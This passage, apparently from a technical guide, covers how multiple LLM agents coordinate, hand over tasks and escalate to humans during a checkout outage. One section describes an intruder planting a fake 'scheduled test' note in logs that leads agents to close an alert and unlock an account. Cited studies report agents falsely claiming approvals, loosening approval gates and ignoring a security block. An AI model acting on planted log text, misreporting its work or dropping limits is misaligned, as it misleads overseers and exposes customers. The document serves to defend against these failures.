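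The workloads were all chosen to produce conflicts, which favours a method like this one, and with only two agents there is little to keep track of. The 5% misjudgement rate would matter more in a long incident. If each notice carried an independent 5% risk, ten notices would give a 40% chance of at least one mistake. A stronger model would probably misjudge fewer notices, but these trials don't show how many fewer.

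CoAgent also depends on every tool declaring what it reads and changes. If the tool that locks the staff account declares only that it changes an account, the repair agent gets no notice that the lock has disabled its release pipeline. Changes that staff or an intruder make outside the tools don't trigger notices either. CoAgent makes the result match some sensible sequence of work, but it doesn't check whether that sequence is right. If the repair agent ranks first and restarts the host, CoAgent keeps that order even though the restart destroys the evidence.

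In a separate test, a tool-building agent created tools with declared effects and undo actions during the work. Agents using these tools solved 63 of 71 cloud problems, while agents with an unrestricted command line solved 45. The whole run also took 20% less time with the tools. This is encouraging for narrow tools, but the tool-builder kept its knowledge from one problem to the next and the command-line agent started without any, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from safer tools and how much from memory.

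Mraz and colleagues found a similar gain from better ordering on a coding task. Running subtasks in parallel without tracking shared data cut the time by about 40% but produced errors. When the planner identified the missing dependencies, the agents completed the task correctly and 1.23 times as fast as when they ran the subtasks in sequence.

### Actions that nothing can undo

No protocol can recall every sent email. The definition of an all-or-nothing agent task in *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) guarantees reversal or compensation only for "recoverable" effects. Mraz and colleagues write that effects in incident response are immediately visible and often irreversible.

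Sometimes a later action can make up for an earlier one, which is called compensation. The usual example is a refund. Compensation may not undo all the effects of the first action. A refunded customer may have missed a rent payment before the money came back, and a corrected status update reaches only some of the people who read the wrong one.

Disclosures of data are harder to undo. If the repair agent accidentally copies a password into a public log, the shop can make the copy useless by changing the password. But if the agent copies customers' home addresses, deleting the log only keeps new readers from seeing them, and anyone who already has the addresses still has them. The only protection is to keep such data away from agents that can publish or send anything.

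The simplest way for the shop to reduce the risk from other irreversible actions is to take them last, after every check that could cancel them. CoAgent makes unrecoverable actions wait until all earlier-ranked agents have finished. But an incident can last for hours, and customers need updates long before then. The shop's commander therefore approves each update separately, and it may contain only facts that someone has just checked.

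An agent can also act tentatively, by making a reservation that lapses unless a second command confirms it. Mraz and colleagues want outside systems to offer this by default. Hotel bookings and card payments already work roughly like this, but most email services would need to add a delay before sending.

Preventing repeated actions requires a separate safeguard. Suppose the reporting agent emails 40,000 customers and crashes before recording that it did so. Its replacement sees no record and sends the email again. An idempotency key, a unique label for the intended action, lets the email service recognise and ignore the second request. The key must be based on the task rather than the email's text, since the replacement will probably word the email differently.

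An undo can cause irreversible harm too. If the repair agent saves the checkout's settings and the containment agent then replaces a stolen password, restoring all the saved settings puts the stolen password back. The shop's undo actions therefore restore a setting only if it still has the value the repair agent gave it. Otherwise, they stop and report to the commander. Checkpoints also never include credentials.

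### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents only read, and duplicate work costs little | No lock, or a simple one | Some wasted searches |
| One short change to one resource | Lease with a fencing token | Something in front of the resource must check the token |
| The change depends on information that may be out of date | Make the change conditional on a version number | The agent has to start again if the number has changed |
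| The system can't check tokens, even through a broker | Waiting period before the next holder | Slower, and unsafe if an agent pauses for longer |
| A repair of several steps with a reliable undo | Checkpoint and severity test, as in STRATUS | One writer at a time; customers feel the failed attempts |
| Long tasks that overlap on a live system | Fixed order and notices, as in CoAgent | Every tool must declare its effects, and agents can misjudge notices |
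| Work on files or code | Separate copies, merged afterwards | Conflicts appear late |
| Nobody can undo the action | Human approval, placed last, with an idempotency key | Delay |

The shop uses leases with tokens for every change, conditional changes for rollbacks, and the severity test for repairs. It doesn't use a system like CoAgent because only two of its agents can change the live checkout and their tasks are usually short. The engineer and the security duty officer take the same leases through the broker when they make changes by hand, so an agent that resumes late can't overwrite their work either.

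## Passing information and tasks between agents

A lease lets the repair agent change the checkout, but it doesn't contain the diagnosis agent's findings or the engineer's decisions. The shop keeps those in a shared incident record, which its agents also use to hand over work.

### The shared incident record

The record has six kinds of entry. The examples show the checkout incident at 02:12, after the on-call engineer has taken command.

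| Entry | What it must contain | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed fact | Measurement, system, release, time, normal value, source | F3: 94% of payments failed from 02:00 to 02:10 on release 8.3; normally 2%; payment records |
| Hypothesis | Explanation, confidence, evidence for and against, a test | H1: release 8.3 broke the payment call; 75%; F3 supports it; test: does 8.3 also fail on the test server? |
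| Task | Aim and one current owner | T2: get customers paying again; diagnosis agent |
| Change made | Action, author, time, undo action | C1: containment agent locked the staff account at 02:04; undo: unlock it |
| Change pending | Action and what it is waiting for | P1: restart of the checkout host; waiting for a verified copy of its memory |
| Decision | Content, author, time, authority | D2: repair agent takes over T2; on-call engineer, 02:11, commander under term 2 |

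Each recorded fact needs the release number because log formats change between releases, and Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent may mistake a new format for new behaviour. They also want the record to list competing hypotheses, each with the symptoms it doesn't explain, so that the first plausible explanation doesn't determine what everyone looks at next.

The record should also list what nobody has checked. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents with private files had to work together by sending messages. One agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent had it and nobody had asked. The shop's agents therefore have to mark missing information as "not looked for", "looked for and not found" or "no access".

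Agents can add log entries but can't edit or delete them, so a correction is a new entry that points to the old one. The broker carries out every change and writes the entry for it, because an agent's own account is less reliable. In one of the negotiations Shekkizhar and colleagues ran, an agent reported "Approved and filed" when its lead could find no approval on file.

Each decision needs a record of who made it and on whose authority. Microsoft's *Establish incident response and post-mortem processes* describes a fictional checkout failure in which the incident commander wasn't sure who could authorise a rollback. Microsoft also has the commander ask the team every 15 to 30 minutes what its current hypothesis is, what it is testing and what it needs. With a good record, the commander can read the answers there instead of interrupting the team.

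### Handing over a task

Agents may not swap tasks on their own, so every handoff starts from a decision by the commander. It then goes through these steps:

1. Request: the current owner posts a request with the task, the new owner, the commander's decision and a deadline.
2. Acceptance: the coordinator checks that the request is complete and that the new owner has the necessary permissions. The new owner then accepts, or refuses and gives a reason.
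3. Re-reading: the new owner reads the live state of the systems and records anything that differs from the request.
4. Release: the old owner confirms that it has nothing running. The coordinator changes the owner in the record and cancels the old owner's leases for the task.

Only the old owner may act on the task until the last step, so the task never has two owners. If the new owner doesn't accept within 60 seconds, the request expires, the old owner keeps the task, and the commander chooses a substitute. A later acceptance has no effect. If the old owner has failed as well, the coordinator marks the task as unowned and blocks changes under it until the commander assigns it.

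In the checkout case, the engineer decides at 02:11 that the evidence is good enough to start repairs. The diagnosis agent sends this message:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Request | R7, sent 02:12:10, expires 02:13:10 |
| From and to | Diagnosis agent, copy 1, to repair agent, copy A |
| Task | T2: get customers paying again; finished when a test payment succeeds |
| Authority | Decision D2, commander, term 2; covers the task only, and a rollback still needs approval |
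| Facts | F1: release 8.3 went live at 01:57 (release pipeline). F3: 94% of payments failed from 02:00 to 02:10 (payment records). F5: a staff account logged in to the host at 02:01 from an unknown address (identity service) |
| Hypotheses | H1: release 8.3 broke the payment call, 75%. H2: an intruder changed the checkout, 15%. Something else, 10% |
| Not looked for | Whether 8.2 has the same fault; whether the host's files match the 8.3 package |
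| Changes made | C1: staff account locked |
| Changes pending | P1: host restart, waiting for the memory copy |
| Limits | Do not restart, shut down or duplicate the existing host |
| Suggested first step | Start a second checkout server from 8.2, which is allowed with notice |
| Still running | Nothing |

The coordinator copies the limits from the record because agents tend to change them when passing work on. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents drop or loosen conditions such as price ceilings and approval gates when delegating tasks. The repair agent uses the confidence figures only to decide what to check first. A model's stated confidence of 75% may be badly calibrated, so no figure replaces an approval.

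The coordinator also gets the new owner's permissions from the broker, because agents can misjudge their own abilities. In one run, an agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched web pages from its command line.

*Maat* (2026) describes a program that does the completeness check by comparing each handoff with an explicit contract before the receiving agent uses it. The same handoff always gets the same result under the same settings. Such a check would have prevented the outage in Microsoft's fictional example, in which a pricing agent wrote explanations so long that they were cut off in the next prompt, and the payment system received prices that weren't numbers. It would not catch a wrong price in the right format.

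Agents also tend not to wait for answers. Lead agents in the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues routinely submitted their work before the agents they had contacted replied, and did so more often in larger teams. Others kept asking the same question after being told the information was unavailable. The shop's coordinator therefore won't close a task while a request under it is open, and it rejects a repeated request unless something in the record has changed.

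### What studies of failed agent teams found

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the best-known classification of these failures. Expert annotators identified 14 kinds of failure in 150 traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did. Their labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then extended the dataset to more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks, with help from a language model that they had checked against the human labels.

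*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from an earlier version with just over 200 traces:

| Category | Example | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification and system design | An agent ignores a constraint in its task | 41.77% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information or ignores a colleague's | 36.94% |
| Checking the result | Nobody tests the output properly | 21.30% |

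These figures are shares of the failures that the annotators found, so they don't measure how likely a team is to fail. The dataset has also grown a lot since then. The figures do suggest that better messages alone would not prevent most failures.

*AgentAsk* (2025) sorted 824 annotated errors in handoffs and found that 36.8% involved corrupted intermediate results, 29.1% missing content, 27.3% ambiguous references and 6.8% a receiver unsuited to the task. The 27.3% is a share of faulty handoffs, not of all handoffs. The shop's numbered entries address ambiguous references directly, because "F5" can mean only one login while "the login" could mean several.

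MAST also covers only some failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub, and 63% were of types with no counterpart in MAST. MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents, so a team that reviews its incidents with MAST alone will probably describe the agents' conversations well but miss faults in the surrounding software.

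Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) later compared failed teams with successful ones in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They labelled 3,211 debates in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds and still ended up wrong. Language models did most of the labelling, and their labels matched those of human annotators well on a sample of 200.

Agents made at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates. But they held on to a wrong framing of the problem in 8% of the successful debates, compared with 60% of the failed ones, and agreed too early in 20% of the successful debates, compared with 71% of the failed ones. Some of this gap may come from the method, because the labels for failed debates started from summaries of what had gone wrong, while the labeller of the successful debates didn't know the outcome.

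Pitre and colleagues also changed one feature of the teams at a time. Letting agents look up sources cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference, and neither did explicit roles. A hierarchy made the answers swing back and forth less, but the teams failed about as often. Access to information also mattered more than team structure in the card-game experiments on incident response. Pitre and colleagues studied debates about exam questions and code among open models, many of them small, so their results are weak evidence about the shop's main reason for having roles, which is to limit what each agent can change.

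### How one log entry can mislead a whole team

Logs contain text that outsiders wrote. Anyone who tries to log in can type a sentence as the user name, and the host will record it. Suppose an intruder uses this to plant a note saying that the 02:01 login is a scheduled security test and that the alert can be closed.

The diagnosis agent reads the note and records as fact that "the 02:01 login was a scheduled test". The triage agent then lowers the severity of the alert, the containment agent unlocks the staff account, and the reporting agent tells the staff that there is no security problem. All three act reasonably on the diagnosis agent's finding, but none has seen the original note. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the diagnosis agent's error "instruction boundary collapse", the failure to separate the instructions an agent should follow from the content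 it is working on.

The other agents are unlikely to catch the mistake. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source, even though the models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One lead agent accepted text that another agent had quoted from websites and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the later agents in a chain stated a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

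Entries can also be false by accident. If the host's clock is six minutes slow, the host will log the 02:01 login at 01:55, before release 8.3 went live. The diagnosis agent might then conclude that an intruder had tampered with the release.

The first defence is to treat telemetry (logs, measurements and other monitoring output) as data. A program puts the time, account and address of each login into fixed fields, and passes on free text only as a quotation with its source. This reduces the risk, but a model that reads the quotation can still treat it as true.

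The second is to accept orders only from authenticated roles. The coordinator attaches the sender's verified identity to every message, and the broker ignores instructions that arrive any other way, including those found in a log and attributed to the commander. Authentication proves only who sent a message, so it doesn't help when a genuine sender has been misled, as the diagnosis agent was.

The shop therefore also requires evidence from two sources that one intruder could not easily alter together before anyone destroys data, isolates a host or removes a protection, for example by unlocking the account. The planted note does not meet this requirement, because the security team's calendar shows no test that night. Checking a second source also reveals the slow clock, because the identity service recorded the same login at 02:01. If only one source exists, the security duty officer decides.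 Locking an account still needs only one source, because a mistaken lock is easy to reverse.

An attack may look like poor coordination between agents. *LumiMAS* (2025) links planted instructions to failures that MAST would class this way, such as an agent withholding information or ignoring another agent. An agent that suddenly stops sharing what it finds on a suspect host is therefore a matter for the security duty officer, even if the cause turns out to be a software fault.

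### Why agreement between similar agents is weak evidence

The record counts sources, not agents. If three agents repeat the same log line, the shop still has one piece of evidence.

Even when two agents judge separately, their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems, because they may make the same mistakes. Suppose the only question is whether release 8.3 caused the failure, both answers are equally likely at first, and each agent is right 90% of the time. One agent's answer then justifies 90% confidence. Two agents with independent errors are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so if they agree, confidence rises to 0.81 / 0.82, or about 99%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to 0.855 / 0.91, or about 94%.

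The debates that Pitre and colleagues studied suggest that a shared model produces such a correlation. Teams with a single model had fewer communication failures but recovered from mistakes less often, perhaps because the agents understood each other easily and shared the same blind spots. Using a different model doesn't help much if it works from the same faulty material. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about software review, where adding more reviewing agents can't remove the risk from incomplete documents that they all share.

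In the debates, errors of premature agreement increased in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. So when the shop wants a second opinion on the cause, it asks the substitute diagnosis agent, which runs on another supplier's model. This agent gets the facts but not the hypotheses, must consult at least one new source, and records its answer before it can read the first agent's.

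### Direct messages, shared records and protocols

Agents could send all this to each other directly, which is quick and keeps sensitive details away from agents that don't need them. But the shop's five agents form ten pairs, and each pair can end up with its own version of events. A shared record gives every agent the same version, but any mistakes in it also reach every agent, and it can grow too long for an agent to read properly.

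The evidence doesn't clearly favour either central coordination or direct contact between agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared the two on database requests and found neither consistently better. They also found that information could arrive in a message but never reach the official record. In one security scenario, an agent named the attacker's real host in its text but entered a decoy in the field that determined which host to contain.

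The shop's agents may ask each other questions directly, but a fact, a change of owner or a decision counts only once it is in the record. The record holds conclusions and links to restricted files rather than the files themselves, because agents in the study often pasted whole files into messages instead of just the facts the receiver needed.

Communication protocols standardise the exchange. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different suppliers find and message each other, which is useful when a security firm's agent has to work with the shop's. But when Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced an A2A connection with a simple relay, they measured no systematic difference in the results, because the failures came from what the messages contained and what force they had.

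A protocol can carry proof of the sender's identity, but the organisation still has to decide what that sender may order. In one simulated release, the security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK". The release agent received the message, but nothing made it obey, and it shipped the package. At the shop, the containment agent sends a block to the broker, which holds the action until the commander decides.

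## Setting the conditions, recipients and time limits for escalation

When the broker holds an action until the commander decides, the commander has to hear about it quickly, and if the commander doesn't answer, someone else has to decide. The shop therefore sets in advance which events require calling a human, whom to call and how long each person has to respond.

### What triggers a call

| Trigger | How the shop measures it | Threshold | Who gets the call |
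| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Share of payments that fail, from the payment records | Over 5% for two minutes | On-call engineer |
| Elapsed time | Coordinator's clock, until a test payment succeeds | 10 minutes, then one hour | On-call engineer, then head of engineering |
| Failed repairs | Attempts that fail the severity test or the test payment | Two | Commander |
| Action outside permission | Requests that the broker refuses | One for a forbidden action, three for any other | Commander |
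| Disagreement between agents | Causes that the two diagnosis agents record separately | Still different after five minutes | Commander |
| Missing data | Age of the newest reading from a source the decision needs | Over two minutes | Commander |
| Suspected compromise | Security alert on a host or account that can reach customers' data | One | Security duty officer |

The coordinator, the broker and the monitoring tools take these measurements, so an agent that has misread the incident can't keep the incident from reaching people. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run online services, also uses system records to count actions outside the affected part of the system and attempts at forbidden operations, such as reading protected secrets.

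The thresholds are only starting points. In Microsoft's example of a fictional shop, a completely blocked checkout with an error rate above 5% is in the most severe class, P1. Senior engineers join when a P1 incident lasts more than an hour, and directors join after two hours. Jackson gives an agent ten minutes to fix a database connection before it must call the database team. Neither Microsoft nor Jackson supports these numbers with data. Microsoft's advice to choose the higher severity when in doubt is sensible, because downgrading an incident later does little harm.

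Two failed repairs, at the shop's limit of five minutes each, use up the same ten minutes. Escalating at that point will sometimes wake an engineer for a fault the agent would have fixed alone, since STRATUS often needed several attempts, but every failed attempt at a live checkout affects customers.

The best evidence for using missing data and disagreement as escalation triggers comes from a system without a language model. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, a program that traces network incidents in Microsoft's cloud to a faulty cable or switch. Fixed rules determine which monitoring sources it must have, which are decisive on their own and which only add support. If a necessary source has sent nothing recent, or the sources contradict each other, CoreSec does not identify a faulty part. It tries again as readings arrive. If it still cannot identify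 the fault after 16 minutes, it passes the incident to the on-call engineers with the partial evidence and a list of the sources that lack recent data.

Missing data caused about 60% of these handovers and conflicting signals about 39%. Over three years and 700,000 incidents, the share of false accusations fell from 18–22% under the previous system to below 1%. CoreSec gave up on 10% of incidents at first and 1.5% more recently. Its developers reported these figures themselves, and they acknowledge that the engineers who later judged the true cause could see CoreSec's answer. On-call staff told them that a confident wrong answer at 3 a.m. takes 20 minutes to disprove. The shop can't wait 16 minutes with its checkout down, so it calls the commander at once while the agents keep looking.

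Suspected compromise needs the strictest trigger, because if an agent wrongly closes a security alert, nobody investigates it. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's systems and had language models sort the security alerts. The models removed 90% of the false alarms they saw, but also 31–44% of the attacks from the analysts' queue. They removed more attacks when an attacker had written cover stories into the logs.

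A fixed policy applied before the model worked better. It sent every alert above a certain risk score straight to the analysts, which covered 80% of the detected attacks. Gemini 4 decided on the remaining 25 and erased none, though it erased four across three new simulations. The whole system still detected only about 60% of the attacks, and the policy doesn't cover attacks that never raise an alert.

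The shop's agents therefore can't close an alert on a host that reaches customers' data. They can close lesser alerts only if they have positive evidence of a harmless cause. The triage instructions in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) have a similar rule, because the alert is the only sign of some attacks. The security staff Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried less about false alarms and more about missed attacks as they delegated more to language models.

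### Why an agent's confidence is not enough

Agents judge their own chances of success badly, so the shop would have an unreliable trigger if each agent called a human only when its confidence dropped below some level. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult programming tasks to agents built on three models. A second agent built on the same model estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

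| Model | Average estimate | Correct solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Subtracting an agent's average overconfidence from its estimates would correct the average, but it wouldn't show which solutions are wrong. When Kaddour and colleagues compared a correct solution with a faulty one, GPT-5.2-Codex gave the correct one the higher estimate only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other two models did slightly worse.

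A drop in confidence during the work was hardly more useful, because it was nearly the same size whether the solution turned out right or wrong. Confidence fell in 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude runs.

Asking the second agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, reduced the share of faulty solutions that received a confident estimate from 72% to 45%. It also roughly doubled the cost of a review, to about 50 cents, which is trivial during an outage.

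Agents' confidence is no safer to rely on when they agree. Before the work started, the three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The shop's disagreement trigger can therefore call a human when two agents differ, but the absence of an alert isn't evidence that the agents are right. These models are about a year old and newer ones may judge themselves better, but the problem isn't limited to one test. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks with every method tried.

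Agents also often fail to ask when they lack information. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and hid, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each. Agents could ask a simulated human for the missing facts. The ranges cover four models from early 2026, with up to three attempts per task:

| Result | Database tasks | Programming tasks |
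| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved with all the facts | 86–91% | 67–85% |
| Solved when the agent had to ask | 5–39% | 1–9% |
| Gaps that the agent asked about | 14–61% | 24–36% |
| Questions that were relevant | 36–55% | 26–57% |

An agent had to close every gap to pass, so the share of gaps it asked about is more informative than the success rate. Most gaps appeared only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Asking the repair agent at the start whether it has everything it needs would therefore miss most problems.

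Models also differ widely in how readily they escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or pass it to a human. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate at 53% accuracy, while the smaller GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91%. The predictions were about things like hotel cancellations and loan approvals, so we can infer little about outages from the exact values. But if the shop swaps one model for another from the same family, the number of calls at night could change a lot even if the instructions stay the same.

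The shop lets low confidence add a call. High confidence never cancels one that another trigger has started.

### A rule for when to wait for a human

The triggers respond to signs of trouble. For an ordinary proposal, such as a rollback, the shop also needs to know whether a human's judgement is worth the delay.

Let *p*ᴀ be the probability that the agent's action is wrong, and *p*ʜ the probability that a human would choose a wrong action. A wrong action costs *L*, waiting for the human takes *d* minutes, and each minute of the outage costs *c*. If the agent acts at once, the expected cost is *p*ᴀ*L*. If it waits for the human, the expected cost is *p*ʜ*L* + *dc*. The agent should therefore escalate when

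(*p*ᴀ − *p*ʜ)*L* > *dc*.

This generalizes the comparison behind the approval gate, since *p*ᴀ − *p*ʜ is the share of wrong actions that a human prevents.

Suppose a wrong rollback costs $90,000, the outage costs $2,000 a minute, and the human needs six minutes and is wrong 5% of the time. Escalating then costs $16,500 on average, of which $12,000 is for the wait and $4,500 is for the human's mistakes. The agent's mistakes cost the same on average when its error rate, *p*ᴀ, is 16,500 / 90,000, or about 18.3%, so the agent should escalate if its error rate is higher and act if it is lower. Escalating saves $6,000 on average when the agent is wrong 25% of the time, but adds $7,500 when it is wrong 10% of the time.

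DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the same kind of threshold for a human who never makes mistakes. With the shop's costs, the agent would then need to be right at least 86.7% of the time, compared with 81.7% when the human is wrong 5% of the time. They also prove that the expected cost rises if the agent consistently overestimates or underestimates its error rate. For example, an agent that has a 30% error rate but estimates it at 15% would act, at an expected cost of $27,000 instead of $16,500.

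Telling a model how much worse an error is than escalating doesn't reliably solve this. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as escalating, its share of correct decisions rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. The share reached 78.8% when the model could also reason at length. Training the model to do the calculation raised the share to 100%, but it fell to about 84% when the model had no figure for accuracy. The calculation is one line of arithmetic, so the shop's coordinator does it.

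The coordinator estimates *p*ᴀ from the results of the agent's earlier proposals of the same kind. After 15 correct rollbacks in a row, the shop could be 95% confident that the error rate is below 18.3%. A small shop might need years to collect that many, and until then it should escalate.

*p*ʜ is just as uncertain. *Incident-Arena* (2026) cites a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. If every other result counts as a wrong action, *p*ʜ is 6.6% and *p*ᴀ is 82.1%, and at the shop's costs it would be worth waiting up to 34 minutes for a human.

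However, those administrators did the repairs themselves, and people who only check an agent's work may do much worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular fault. If the engineer at 02:00 reads only the agent's summary, *p*ʜ could be almost as high as *p*ᴀ, and the six minutes would be wasted.

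### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats *L* as an average, which hides the difference between a harmful mistake and an irreversible one. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares restarting a database with clearing a cache. Both might have a 70% chance of success, but the restart affects far more of the system and is much harder to undo.

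Dai and colleagues' program sets separate limits for how far an action's effects spread, how hard it is to reverse and how uncertain its outcome is, and it rules out any action that exceeds even one limit. In one test on a payment service, the program rejected a restart as too hard to reverse and closed the connections gradually instead, which resolved the incident in 52 seconds. When the researchers merged the three risks into one score, the share of failed or harmful repairs rose from 11.2% to 15.2%. They generated the training data by simulating an operator, so a real company's results could differ. The shop uses its cost rule only for actions that somebody can undo, and it uses the permission table for the rest.

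The rule also counts only the outage as harm from waiting. While an intruder is copying customers' data, *c* must include that damage too.

The calculation also leaves out human workload. Every call takes attention from the next one, so *p*ʜ rises as calls accumulate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes reviewers who come to trust the automated output too much, approve it by reflex and eventually lose the skill to check it. If *p*ʜ rises from 5% to 15%, the shop's threshold for *p*ᴀ rises from 18.3% to 28.3%, because calling a tired human helps less.

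Better agents don't necessarily need less human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems that had almost the same accuracy when they worked alone. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work to reach 76% reliability, but only 29.6% of the other's. A company choosing an agent should ask how much of its work people would have to review to reach a given level of reliability.

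Dai and colleagues reduce the on-call engineer's load by escalating less when the engineer is busy. At high load, their program escalated 2.8% of decisions, compared with 7.2% for a version with a fixed threshold. Escalating less is reasonable for minor faults, but people are busiest in the worst incidents, when a wrong action can do the most harm, so the shop calls a second person instead.

Finally, *d* changes during an incident. Once the engineer is awake and reading the record, an answer may take one minute. The cost of waiting then falls to $2,000 and the threshold for *p*ᴀ falls to about 7.2%, so agents should bring many more questions to an engineer who is already working than to one who is asleep. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves for a simplified model that the best threshold changes as the work proceeds, although the experiment had a small language model escalate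 to a larger one rather than to a person.

### The contact chain

| Step | Recipient | Channel | Time limit | What agents may do meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | On-call engineer | Paging app | 5 minutes | Read, run tests away from the live checkout, lock the staff account |
| 2 | Deputy | Phone call through another provider | 5 minutes | The same |
| 3 | Next engineer on the rota | Both | 5 minutes | The same |
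| 4 | Head of engineering, and everyone above again | Both, every five minutes | Until somebody accepts | Read only |

A separate chain starts at the same time with the security duty officer and continues through the security rota to the head of security. The timer stops only when a person accepts, because a delivery receipt shows only that a phone is switched on. The five-minute limit gives people time to wake up. A deputy who replaces a commander during the incident has only two minutes, because the first call has already put them on standby.

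If each of the three engineers answers within five minutes 80% of the time, the chance that none has answered after 15 minutes is 0.2³, or 0.8%. This assumes that they answer independently, which isn't true if they are sometimes unavailable at the same time, such as when they travel together.

Calling people in turn wakes fewer of them but can delay the response. At $2,000 a minute, 15 minutes without an answer costs $30,000. If the shop calls the engineer and the deputy together, the chance that neither answers in the first five minutes is 4%, compared with 20% for the engineer alone. Whenever the checkout is completely down, the shop therefore calls the people in the first two steps at the same time. Microsoft's fictional shop pages every on-call engineer at once for a P1 incident.

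The agent never treats an unanswered call as approval, even when the cost rule would have it act. If nobody will answer for an hour, waiting costs $120,000 and a wrong rollback would cost $90,000, so under the rule the agent should act however unreliable it is. The shop accepts a longer outage because its figure for *L* is a guess, and because an unanswered call may be a sign that more is broken than anybody has noticed.

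The shop makes one exception, for data theft. The head of security has authorized the broker in advance to disconnect the host from the network if two independent sources show customers' data leaving the host and nobody in the security chain has answered for 15 minutes. A human has still made the decision, with more time to think than someone responding at night would have.

The contact table also lists people who need to know but have nothing to decide. In Microsoft's fictional incident, the team that looks after customers heard nothing for 25 minutes.

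### When the failed system carries the call

Even if the three engineers are never on the same flight, they all rely on one paging system. If that system fails 1% of the time, the chance that nobody answers rises from 0.8% to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.008, or about 1.8%. A fourth engineer reduces this only to about 1.2%, and adding more engineers can't bring it below 1%. With three engineers and a second, independent paging system, it returns to about 0.8%.

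During an outage, a shared failure is much more likely if the paging system depends on the failed service. In the October 2025 outage, AWS customers could not open, view or update support cases from 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a subsystem that supplies account information returned invalid responses that locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass that subsystem if it failed to respond, but invalid responses did not trigger the bypass.

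From 11:51 p.m. to 1:25 a.m., many customers also had trouble logging in to the console they use to manage their systems. Some who used the root credential, the most powerful login an account has, got errors even in other regions, so an engineer who answered the call within a minute might still have been unable to do anything.

The shop therefore keeps three things outside its main cloud provider: the second paging system, the contact list and a way to sign in to the broker. The coordinator sends a signal every minute to a small program at another company, and the program calls the engineers after three missed signals. The engineers also keep the phone numbers on paper. A paging system can report success without reaching anybody, so the coordinator starts the second channel whenever a person hasn't accepted.

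### One call for each problem

Five agents that notice the same outage could each call a human separately, so the shop sends all requests for a human through the coordinator, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also recommends. In the design recommended there, the coordinating software decides whether to pass a request on. The shop's coordinator may combine requests but can't drop one, because a mistake there would prevent every agent from reaching a human.

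A request is added to an open call if both concern the same fault and the same decision. The engineer's phone rings again only if the severity rises, a time limit passes or a new decision is needed. CoreSec does something similar with network faults. If at least two-thirds of the switches below a larger switch look unhealthy, it reports the larger one and suppresses reports about the others.

Combining too many alerts can hide a second incident. Canale's system puts all alerts about one machine or account within 24 hours into a single file for the analyst, which usually saves work. At the checkout, the failed payments and the suspicious login concern the same host, and an analyst might miss the login in a single file titled "checkout down". The shop therefore never combines a security alert with an outage, even when they turn out to have the same cause.

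Duplicates can also be mistaken for confirmation. CoreSec's developers found that a neighbouring service's health summary partly repeated CoreSec's own earlier conclusions. CoreSec treated these as new evidence, which hid unrelated failures for hours. The coordinator therefore records which observation each request relies on.

Microsoft warns that Azure SRE Agent may process one incident twice if a customer adds a response plan that overlaps with the default plan. The product creates that default plan when the customer first connects it to their alerts.

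### Reporting deadlines

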